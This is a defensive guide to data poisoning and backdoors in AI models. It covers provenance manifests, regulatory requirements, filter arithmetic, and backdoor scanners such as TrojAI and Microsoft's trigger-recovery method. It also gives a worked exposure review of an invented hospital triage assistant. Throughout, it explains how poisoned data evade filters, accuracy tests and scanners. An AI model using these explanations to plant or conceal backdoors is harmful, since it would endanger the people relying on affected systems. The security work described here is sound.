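C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for attaching signed histories to photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the standard to datasets, software and models. The signed record, called a manifest, contains a file's hash and can list the files used to make it, which C2PA calls ingredients. A photograph file can contain its own manifest, but existing dataset formats don't support this, so a dataset's manifest goes in a separate file. If the dataset consists of many files, one top-level manifest can list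 a hash for each.

A model's manifest can name its training data as ingredients. A fine-tuned model's ingredients are the model it started from and the fine-tuning dataset. C2PA suggests doing the same for checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, so that each one links to the previous checkpoint and the data used since. A developer can then follow these links to find every model trained on a particular dataset, either directly or through an earlier model.

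The guidance also covers how data is divided into training and test sets, because someone who can move examples between them can poison a model without writing any examples. Someone who controls the order of the examples can do the same.

A dataset's hash can verify, as C2PA writes, that no poisoning attack has modified the dataset, but only for attacks that happen after somebody computes the hash. C2PA goes too far when it says a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions", because the bank's March delivery could have carried a flawless manifest.

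A manifest is also only the signer's claim about how a model was made. A developer could list a clean dataset and train on another. To make this harder, C2PA allows manifests to include an attestation, which is evidence about the software and machines that produced the model.

### What official guidance and EU law ask for

In guidance issued in May 2025, NSA and its partner agencies make several requests of suppliers. Curators should sign the original data, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Curators who publish lists of web addresses should recheck the addresses from time to time and remove or flag anything that has changed. Buyers should "strongly consider" demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Companies that build large general-purpose models should ideally explain how they filter their data and provide test results showing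 that the filtering works.

The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably. The bank's vendor could sign it in good faith, because nobody there except worker 417 knows about the poison. A certificate still gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, and a vendor that has to sign one may check its workers more carefully.

The agencies ask buyers to inspect data before accepting them, sign them on arrival and store every lasting change as a new entry. They also advise verifying the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stopping the run and auditing the whole database. This check covers changes that the earlier ones miss, since an intruder or a cloud host's employee could alter the stored data months after they arrived. The agencies can't compel a private developer to follow this advice.

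Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Developers should check these dates against the current text of the Act.

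Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Under the Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most heavily. An analyst could learn from a summary that a model was trained on a dataset of links to images, and then ask how the developer downloaded the images. The summary contains no hashes or lists of individual pages, so it can't show whether somebody changed a page before the developer copied it.

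### Checks on the data

Filters run between collection and training. The NSA and its partners recommend running them again before every process that changes a model, including each round of fine-tuning. The agencies also call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe a method.

A filter with a high detection rate can still flag mostly clean documents. Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It removes 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. Losing 1% of the clean data does little harm, so the filter may well be worth using. But only about one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned, so an investigator who opened a hundred of them would probably find no poisoned ones.

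If an attack needs k poisoned documents and the filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to supply about:

k / (1 − r)

To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter that catches 90% of them, an attacker must submit about 2,500. This is a serious obstacle for someone who posts comments on other people's websites, but hardly one for a data vendor. This calculation holds only if the filter catches each document independently. Real poisoned documents tend to share a style, so a filter that misses one fluent false claim may miss them all.

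*Outlier detection* turns each example into a list of numbers and discards examples whose numbers are far from the rest. This can work against strings of random characters. The answers by worker 417 look like ordinary bank advice, so they wouldn't stand out, but the program might well discard honest examples in an uncommon dialect. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, researchers poisoned preference data for DPO. Simple anomaly detection didn't stop the attack, and poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data was enough to cause harm.

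Comparing data with a trusted version is a stronger check where one exists, as with exchange prices or established medical facts. For web images, the NSA and its partners suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker then has to control many sites, but the developer loses most of the unusual pictures, which appear on only one or two. Such comparisons do not help much with the bank's examples, because no reference list of correct advice about retirement savings would cover every question.

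The joint guidance also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison so that the model forgets it, if there are only a few poisoned examples. This may help against indiscriminate damage, but the results of Souly and colleagues make it doubtful that it would work against backdoors.

### Why a normal accuracy score says little about a backdoor

After training, a developer normally measures accuracy on a test set. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, a the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and b its accuracy on inputs with the trigger. The overall score is:

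(1 − q)a + qb

If the test set doesn't contain the trigger, the model's behaviour on triggered inputs has no effect on its score. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a model that always fails on it loses at most 0.001 percentage points. A tester who drew such inputs at random would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, and would then have to notice the one strange answer.

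*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Across four standard benchmarks, the backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within roughly 2.5% of that of models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison.

Scores did shift on one of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They changed by up to 10%, falling in models with a backdoor that disabled refusals and rising in models that had learned to be negative on cue. Hughes and colleagues conclude that developers can use such shifts as a warning. However, a developer can only see a shift by comparing the model with a clean version of it, which the researchers assume defenders don't have. An unexplained rise or fall in scores is still a good reason to look more closely.

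Monitoring a model in use can also miss poisoning. The joint guidance suggests that gradual changes in performance probably come from changes in the world, and abrupt ones from an attack. A backdoor from the original training set causes neither kind of change until somebody uses the trigger.

### Searching a trained model for backdoors

From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop tests that find backdoors in finished models. It focused on these because many organisations get their models from other companies and never see the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

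*Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has clean and poisoned models of the same type to learn from. In very large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* runs the model and searches for an input that sets off suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

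Research teams submitted detectors to NIST, which ran them on clean and poisoned models the teams had never seen. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The report lists trigger-inversion results for 17 rounds, covering tasks from recognising street signs to detecting malicious network traffic. The best team scored at least 0.91 in 15 of them, and two teams scored 1.00 in a round on language models.

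Detection and false-alarm rates both depend on the score at which the tester raises an alarm, so an AUC alone doesn't determine either. If the scores of clean and poisoned models followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 would let a tester catch about 63% of poisoned models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Cutting false alarms to 1% would reduce the detection rate to 37%. A company checking a thousand downloaded models, nearly all of them clean, would have to choose between wrongly flagging dozens of them and missing most of the real backdoors.

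The perfect scores on language models also came under favourable conditions. NIST had made all the models by fine-tuning existing ones, and the report notes that detection is much easier when a tester can compare a model with its starting point. Every trigger in the official test had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and at worst a detector did no better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but less reliable backdoors matter because even the most effective one in Hu and colleagues' terminal agents worked only about half the time on a single try.

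Clean models also made detection harder, because they can learn accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and these "natural trojans" are hard for a detector to distinguish from planted ones. The report concludes that today's large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This conclusion is harsher than the report's scores suggest, but most of those scores come from much smaller models, and the programme did not test models with more than about seven billion parameters.

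### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, found a way to shorten the list of possible triggers. Models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study repeated poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Get the model to repeat training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings.
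2. **Find strings that recur.** If many of the outputs contain the same unusual phrase, it becomes a candidate.
3. **Score the candidates.** A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, give more predictable output and depart from its usual answer.
4. **Test the best ten.** The scanner adds each one to ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

The scanner needs the model's files but no training data and no clean model for comparison. It found 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and five of six with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be substantial, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

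Scanning is easier because a backdoor often responds to an inexact version of its trigger. In some models, a fragment of the trigger could set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase.

The study describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is fair for the search, but the last step in the tests on insecure code used a program that counts security flaws, which a tester who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to run. The test models had up to 14 billion parameters, and all had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. A model poisoned in pretraining and then trained on a lot of clean data might repeat less of the poisoned data.

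Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner can't examine models that a company offers only as an online service, and it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. Backdoors triggered by a meaning rather than a particular phrase are especially hard for it to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting, so it tests the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the complete scanner.

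### What a tester has to know in advance

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models contain countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a request to answer in Spanish changes every word of the output, so a scanner that looks for any phrase with a large effect would raise many false alarms. Microsoft's results show that the claim is too strong for backdoors with a fixed reply, but it seems right for subtler ones. The bank's chatbot rightly changes its advice when a customer mentions retirement, and only someone who suspects biased recommendations would check which account it names.

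Hughes and colleagues tested whether a defender can find a planted trigger with the model's files and knowledge of which behaviour to look for, but no training data. The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but the test favoured the defender because the researchers had added the trigger to the list. Three methods that search by following the model's gradients never found the trigger, and instead kept finding strings that break the safety training of many models, backdoored or not.

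False leads were also common. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose labels change this easily is suspicious in itself, and a developer has good reason not to release it, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

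A clean scan is weaker evidence than a positive one. If a scanner recovers a phrase that makes a model write insecure code, the developer can confirm the finding by testing the phrase. If the scanner finds nothing, the model may be clean or may have one of the many backdoors that the scanner can't detect.

### Why deleting the data doesn't repair the model

Suppose a colleague reports worker 417 to the bank in July. The bank can delete the 100 examples within minutes, but the chatbot has already learned from them and will keep recommending the savings account.

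A model with a single number, w, shows why the bank can't undo the damage by subtracting the change made by the poisoned step. Suppose w starts at 0 and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. The examples are an honest 2, a poisoned 10 and another honest 2, in that order. Training moves w from 0 to 1, then to 5.5, then back to 3.75. Without the poison, w would have finished at 1.5. The poisoned step added 4.5, but subtracting 4.5 from 3.75 gives −0.75, which is also wrong, because the poison changed how far the last honest example moved w. In a real model, billions of numbers influence each other in this way over many thousands of steps.

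More honest 2s would gradually bring w close to 2, but a backdoor can be more stubborn, since clean examples rarely contain its trigger.

### Quarantine, rollback and retraining

The bank should first move the 100 examples to quarantine, a store that no training job can read. Deleting them would destroy the best evidence of what the backdoor does. The bank should also quarantine the rest of worker 417's examples until somebody has reviewed them.

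Next, the bank has to find out which models are affected. Suppose its records show this history:

| Model | Starting point | New training data | Affected by worker 417? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January chatbot | A downloaded base model | The vendor's January delivery | No, if the log shows that worker 417 wrote none of it |
| March chatbot | January chatbot | The vendor's March delivery | Yes, directly |
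| May chatbot | March chatbot | Examples by the bank's own staff | Yes, through the March chatbot |
| June phone assistant | A different base model | Answers that the May chatbot wrote | Possibly, through those answers |

C2PA's family tree is useful here because it links the March delivery to all three later models. Somebody who looked only at the May chatbot's new data would think the chatbot was clean. The bank can return to the January chatbot the same day if it kept a copy, then repeat the March and May training without the quarantined examples. To repeat the training, it needs *versioned data*, a saved copy of exactly what went into each training run. Without one, engineers would have to reconstruct the March dataset from memory and old emails, and might put the poison back.

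Rollback is much less useful when the poison was in the pretraining data. Developers usually shuffle these data, so poisoned documents appear throughout the run. If 250 of them are placed at random, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the training (1/251). A checkpoint from before that point preserves almost none of the training, and the only sure remedy is to pretrain the model again.

Few developers would do that for one backdoor, so many would try to repair the model they have. The quarantined examples make this easier because they show the trigger and the behaviour, both of which a developer must know to do the kind of corrective training that Souly and colleagues tried.

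TrojAI scored such repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success that the repair removed by the share of the model's general ability that remained, so a perfect repair scores 1. The best entry on a language-model leaderboard reproduced by Reese and colleagues scored 0.52, about what a repair would score if it halved the attack's success without reducing the model's general ability. They write that nobody can yet guarantee complete removal.

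Hughes and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to weaken backdoors by removing parts of the model. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, lowered the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. They sometimes grew stronger when the researchers removed 90% of a model, which left it scoring no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

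Whichever route the bank takes, it can use the quarantined examples to test the new chatbot, asking it about retirement in many different ways. It also has to keep the customer conversations from March to July out of future training, because some contain the poisoned chatbot's advice.

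## Reviewing a system's architecture for exposure

The bank's clean-up would have been easier if somebody had asked, before the first training run, who could add or change the vendor's examples and how anyone would detect a bad one. In an architecture review, reviewers ask both questions about every source of training data. They don't need evidence of an attack, or even a finished model.

### The steps of a review

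1. List every flow of data that ends in a training step. Start at the training jobs and work backwards, because a job's settings name the folders and tables it reads, whereas a diagram shows only what somebody remembered to draw.
2. Name everyone who can write to each flow, including companies that only store the data or pass them on.
3. Mark the trust boundary, where the data come under the developer's control. If the data leave again, for example because a contractor cleans them, mark their return as another boundary.
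4. Ask whether the data can change after somebody approves them.
5. Ask whether the provider's identity survives into training. Open the file that the training job reads and look for a field that names the provider.
6. Find the checks that do not depend on the provider. For each check, write down who supplied the answers it treats as correct.
7. Match each provider's access to the attacks it allows, according to whether the provider writes labels, inputs, whole examples or preference marks.
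8. Rank the exposures by how much harm they could do and how hard it would be to recover.

Any listed flow that an outsider can write to without an independent check is an exposure. The other steps show what an attacker could do with it and what the developer should fix.

Engineers tend to answer questions about a system's architecture from memory, and may remember the system as it was a year ago. It helps to ask for the settings of each training job, the list of accounts that can write to each data store, and a few lines of each training file.

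### Microsoft's guidance of 2019

Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect it and developers depended on uncurated public datasets. They instruct readers to assume that both the data and the provider are compromised. A reviewer therefore cannot accept "We trust this vendor" as an answer, and the developer has to name something else that would reveal a bad delivery.

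The guidance contains dozens of review questions, many of them about stolen models or leaked private data. These are the most useful ones for poisoning, slightly reworded:

- If somebody poisoned the data, how would you know?
- Who can contribute to the datasets you train on?
- Can the provider warn its customers about a breach, and does it have a way to do so?
- If you found a problem, could you trace it to the moment it entered the dataset?
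- Can you quarantine the bad data, go back to an earlier model and retrain?
- How would you attack your own data sources to harm a competitor?

The question about harming a competitor is surprisingly useful, because the engineers who built a pipeline usually know its weakest point but have never had a reason to mention it. The question about how the developer would know needs a follow-up, because "accuracy would drop" is a fair answer for indiscriminate damage but a poor one for a targeted error or a backdoor.

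The suggested defences are now less useful than the questions. Marshall and colleagues recommend measuring the training data every day and raising an alert when its distribution shifts, because they expect poisoning to add outliers. This would probably catch a crude attack but miss the examples written by the bank's worker 417, which looked like all the others.

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues rate targeted poisoning as "Critical" and indiscriminate poisoning as "Important", one level lower. That order is sensible because people soon notice when a model stops working. Their 2019 companion guide for sorting reported security problems refers readers to a separate severity classification from Microsoft's Security Response Center, which is where an analyst should look for the company's current ratings.

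### Shostack's objection

Marshall and colleagues put their advice under a heading about changing the way reviewers view trust boundaries. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends, 2020), Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist, wrote that the advice seemed to be to consider where the training data come from and notice the trust boundaries there. He didn't see why that was a new view rather than a reminder to track all trust boundaries. For instance, the question about training on user-supplied inputs is unnecessary once somebody has drawn a data-flow diagram that includes the training data.

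A security team that already does threat modelling can use the same technique to find exposure to data poisoning, provided its diagram includes the training flows. For example, one oil company scraped prices from a website. It had a trust boundary at the scraper, which an ordinary threat-modelling diagram would have shown.

A check at the boundary protects a training job less than it protects a conventional program. A conventional program can reject a price that isn't a number, and a number that passes usually can't rewrite the program. A training job learns from every number that passes, including false ones in the correct format. Reviewers who apply their usual standards may therefore see that the developer validates input at the boundary and wrongly mark that boundary as safe.

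Shostack also objected that review questions suggest a security adviser arrives at the end of a project, when most of the design is settled. He reworded some of them for the start, so that "how would you know?" becomes "how will you know?", and added one about what the team will do to onboard each new data source. Early on, a developer can still require in a labelling contract that the vendor deliver every annotator's individual labels. After delivering the data, the vendor may no longer have them.

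### Newer guidance from Microsoft, OWASP and MITRE

For training data, Microsoft's 2019 guidance remains more useful than its later guides, which mostly address other dangers. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to map where untrusted data enter a system, but it concentrates on prompts, tools and agents. It treats every boundary where outside data can influence "prompts, memory, or actions" as high-risk by default. That list omits training, and the guide mentions data poisoning only in passing. *Complete AI threat modeling* asks teams to document data flows and trust boundaries during design, and still links to the 2019 guidance.

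OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes poisoning in its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Its entry on poisoning, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), recommends tracking where data come from, vetting vendors and keeping versions of datasets. It also suggests storing information from users in a searchable database instead of training on it, so that the developer can correct it without retraining. This is one of the few suggestions in these documents that removes a training exposure, although a false entry in the database could still produce wrong answers. The entry also names federated learning as a way to reduce the effect of altered data, which is harder to understand because federated learning lets every participant contribute to training.

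OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August. Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that three quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from records of real incidents, and that the poisoning entry now also covers attacks on fine-tuning. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third and pushed two other entries down a place, so poisoning's lower rank doesn't mean that it has become rarer.

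HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026) summarises the new entry as including systems that keep learning from unvalidated content. The only remedies it lists are rechecking the data, retraining and replacing the model, so a review should establish how long each would take.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its July 2026 release defines training data poisoning as adding, removing or changing examples, altering labels, or manipulating feedback and the way a developer collects data. An earlier version, *Poison Training Data*, mentioned only data and labels, and described the result as a weakness that a trigger activates later. An analyst using that wording could easily have overlooked a rating button, which collects feedback that an attacker could manipulate.

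Separate entries in ATLAS cover outside labelling services and the purchase of expired domains. The catalogue also lists countermeasures, such as restricting who can write to training data, verifying file hashes, testing for backdoors, and cleaning the data before training and again whenever a model keeps learning. It works well as a checklist for finding attacks that a review has missed. An analyst can't use it to judge whether a particular check is independent, because that depends on who supplies the data and who runs the check.

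### An invented example: a hospital triage assistant

Suppose a software company builds an assistant for a hospital emergency department that sees 250 patients a day. The system and its figures are invented. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms and measurements, and the assistant suggests questions to ask and an urgency level from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait).

The company starts with a general language model and continues its pretraining on 60,000 pages of medical text. A university group published the list of page addresses two years ago, and the company downloads the current pages whenever it rebuilds the assistant.

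It then fine-tunes the model on two kinds of example. A labelling contractor assigned urgency levels to 8,000 past cases, with one annotator per case, and labelled another 800 for testing. Another company's language model wrote 20,000 practice conversations between nurses and patients. The cases and the conversations go into the same file, which has no field for the provider.

When clinicians disagree with a level the assistant suggests, they enter the right one. This happens about 40 times a day. The model trains on the day's corrections at 2 a.m., and the new version goes live at 6 a.m.

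The assistant also looks up treatment guidelines in a reference library that a medical publisher maintains. No training job reads the library. The analyst has also opened the correction records, which contain the patient's details, the suggested level and the corrected level, but no text from the library.

The clinicians count as providers because they work for the hospital, and the software company doesn't control them. If the hospital had built the assistant itself, a dishonest clinician would be an insider instead, but the same checks would help.

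The table lists the training flows in order of priority, followed by the library.

| Flow | Who can write to it | Missing checks | Likely attack | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly corrections | Anyone with a hospital login, including temporary staff who share one | No second opinion on a correction, and no test between training and release | Targeted errors, or a backdoor | Release a new version weekly, after testing it on cases that senior clinicians have marked separately |
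| Contractor-labelled cases | Annotators, the contractor's managers and any subcontractors | Only one label per case, and the contractor also labelled the test cases | Targeted errors, such as levels that are too low for one group of patients | Have hospital clinicians re-mark the cases where a low level would be most dangerous |
| Web medical text | Site owners, hosting companies, buyers of expired domains and visitors who can comment | No comparison between the page the university group chose and the page the company downloaded | False medical beliefs, or a backdoor | Keep one dated copy, and drop pages whose domains have changed owner since the group made the list |
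| Generated conversations | The company that runs the other model, and anyone who poisoned that model's training data | No record of the model's version, and no clinician has read a sample | A shift in belief or preference, such as a habit of leaving out an important question | Record the version, and have clinicians review a sample |
| Reference library | The publisher and its authors | Not relevant to training | Wrong answers for as long as a page is wrong | Review it separately, as a source for answers |

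The entry for corrections lists a backdoor because one nurse can write a whole example by entering a patient's symptoms and then correcting the level. The contractor's annotators can only choose the level, so to plant a backdoor they would need cases that already contained a trigger, such as the name of a particular clinic.

### Why the corrections come first

In the worst plausible case, the model assigns urgency level 4 to a patient with a heart attack, who then sits in the waiting room. Corrections and labelled cases train the model directly on urgency levels, so they should rank above the web text and the conversations.

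The corrections rank higher than the labelled cases because they take effect sooner and are harder to undo. A false correction entered in the evening can influence the assistant by the next morning. Each night's training starts from the previous night's model, and the company keeps only the last seven versions. If a nurse enters false corrections for ten days before anyone notices, every saved version will have learned from some of them. The company would have to go back to the original fine-tuned model and retrain it on the honest corrections, but the shared login makes it impossible to tell which ones those are.

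A temporary nurse who entered ten false corrections per shift would reach 100 in ten shifts, more than Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Their experiment used a different model and a much easier task, so the comparison doesn't predict what would happen at the hospital, but it does show that one person could supply a quantity that has worked elsewhere. If each nurse had an individual account, it would be hard to miss that a quarter of the day's corrections came from one nurse.

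Weekly releases delay legitimate improvements by up to a week, and some clinicians will object. The company can also offer a less burdensome safeguard by requiring a second clinician's approval only for corrections that lower the urgency. If 15 of the 40 daily corrections do so and each takes three minutes to check, the hospital will spend 45 minutes a day on checks. Corrections that raise the urgency can also do harm by overloading the department, but staff would notice the queues.

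The labelled cases come second. Once the company knew which labels were false, it could fine-tune the model again in two days, but it might never find out. Suppose a manager at the contractor lowers the urgency of 40 chest-pain cases in younger women before delivery. If hospital clinicians re-marked 400 of the 8,000 cases at random, they would find two of the 40 on average and have a 13% chance of finding none. Two odd labels would look like ordinary disagreement. If they re-marked all 300 chest-pain cases instead, they would see all 40 together with less work.

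Web text ranks third, although it has by far the most potential writers, because it doesn't assign urgency levels and the later training on cases may correct some of what the model learns from it. Recovery would take perhaps three weeks, the longest of the four, because the company would have to repeat the continued pretraining and everything after it. An analyst who gave more weight to recovery could reasonably rank web text second.

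The conversations rank last because the company can identify them in the shared file by their format and retrain in two days. But an assistant that had learned from them not to ask about chest pain could miss a heart attack as surely as one that had learned the wrong levels. If the clinicians' sample showed gaps of that kind, this flow would rank higher.

The company needn't make the repairs in this order. It's worth first adding a field for the provider to the fine-tuning file, with a code for each annotator, which might take an engineer an afternoon. This doesn't close any of the exposures on its own, but it makes recovery from two of them much easier.

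### Where likelihood comes in

For AI systems, Microsoft recommends using a risk's impact to set its priority and its likelihood to choose the response. It advises against the traditional method of multiplying harm by likelihood because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

That argument doesn't apply to the hospital, because with 250 patients a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in 11 years. The recommendation still suits poisoning, for two other reasons. Nobody has reliable figures for how often people poison training data, so multiplying impact by likelihood would be mostly guesswork. And an attacker chooses when to trigger a backdoor, so the failures it causes are not random.

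Likelihood is more useful for deciding what kind of check to build. Thousands of strangers can write to the web pages, so the company needs an automatic check that runs on every page. The contractor has a few dozen annotators, so a person can feasibly review anything unusual from them.

### Answers that reassure too much

The company would still need clinicians to re-mark the chest-pain cases even if, as somebody there will probably reply to the analyst's findings, the contractor is reputable. The contractor's owners may well be reputable, but they didn't label the cases. The company should vet data vendors rigorously, as OWASP recommends, but vetting mainly shows whether a vendor intends to deliver good work and is able to.

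An encrypted connection, another common answer, delivers the manager's 40 false levels as accurately as the other 7,960. Marshall and colleagues also ask whether the connection is secure, but their follow-up question, whether the provider can report a breach, is more revealing. If the contractor has no procedure for reporting a breach, the company may learn about one from the news.

An analyst should convert every percentage into a number of examples before deciding whether to worry, because percentages can make a risk look too small or too large. Experiments on backdoors suggest that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share, so 40 false labels may matter even if they are only 0.5% of the cases. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites the *Nature Medicine* study of false medical text as evidence that poisoning is no longer theoretical, but the study doesn't show that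 a poison rate of 0.001% is always enough. If the hospital's web pages average 800 tokens, the whole collection has 48 million tokens, and 0.001% of that is 480 tokens, less than one page. The study used a far larger dataset, so it doesn't show that one bad page could poison the assistant.

The company may also point out that accuracy hasn't changed since the last delivery. About four of the 800 test cases would be of the kind the manager altered. If the assistant got all four wrong, its score would drop by half a percentage point, but chance alone can easily move the score of a model with 85% accuracy by more than a point on a test this size. If the manager had altered the test labels in the same way, the score wouldn't drop at all.

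### Alarms about data that never reach training

No training job uses the reference library, so its publisher can't poison the model through it. The library still looks like the most alarming part of the design, because the publisher is an outside company that can change any page at any time, and the assistant passes on information from those pages to nurses.

Disagreements about what "poisoning" means make this false alarm more likely. OWASP's 2025 entry includes poisoned embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to find relevant text, and Vectra AI includes everything a model retrieves. A reviewer using either definition could correctly report that the hospital's library is open to poisoning. The software company might then plan to retrain the model, which would take two days and leave the wrong page in place. Reviewers should therefore state whether the data change the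 model or only its current answers.

Other harmless flows can look like training flows on a diagram. The hospital might collect satisfaction ratings for a monthly report, or keep logs for 30 days to investigate faults. An arrow from the assistant to a box labelled "feedback" shows only that somebody stores the feedback. To tell whether the flow is harmless, the analyst can check whether any training job has permission to read that store. If a job has permission but doesn't use it, the flow isn't an exposure yet, but an engineer could make it one by changing a single line of settings. The unused permission can be removed without disrupting training.

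Test data aren't a training flow, because the model doesn't learn from them, but whoever controls them can hide poison that arrives by another route. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* lists test and training data as sensitive information that developers have to secure, and a reviewer should draw both on the diagram.

### When the diagram doesn't contain the answer

The hospital diagram has a box labelled "base model" with no arrow leading into it. The company didn't build that model from scratch, so someone else supplied it, and others supplied its training data. A missing arrow therefore doesn't mean there was no supplier. Microsoft likewise tells teams to model the system as it operates, "not the simplified version of design docs".

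The analyst should record the exposure as unknown, and name someone who could find out and a date by which they should. "No exposure found" would be wrong because readers will assume that somebody looked, and "exposed" would be wrong because the supplier may have good checks that the diagram doesn't show.

The analyst doesn't need to resolve every unknown, because a firm answer to any one of the three exposure questions can settle the matter. For this review, the analyst doesn't need to know who edits the reference library, because the library is never used in training. Similarly, if senior clinicians independently marked all 8,000 cases and the company used only the labels they agreed with, it would matter much less who the contractor's subcontractors were.

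This kind of shortcut doesn't work for the base model. The assistant inherits the effects of all the base model's training, and the company has no independent check that would find a backdoor in it. If the supplier will say only that it trained the model on "publicly available data", the analyst can conclude that outsiders wrote much of the data and that nobody at the company knows how the supplier checked it. For planning, the company should treat this as an exposure, because a wrong guess could lead to a patient's death.

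The project can still go ahead. The company can ask other suppliers the same questions and choose the one with the best answers. It can also limit what a hidden fault could do, for example by letting the assistant raise the urgency level that a nurse has chosen but never lower it. A poisoned model could still waste the department's time, but it couldn't downgrade a patient whose heart attack a nurse had recognised.
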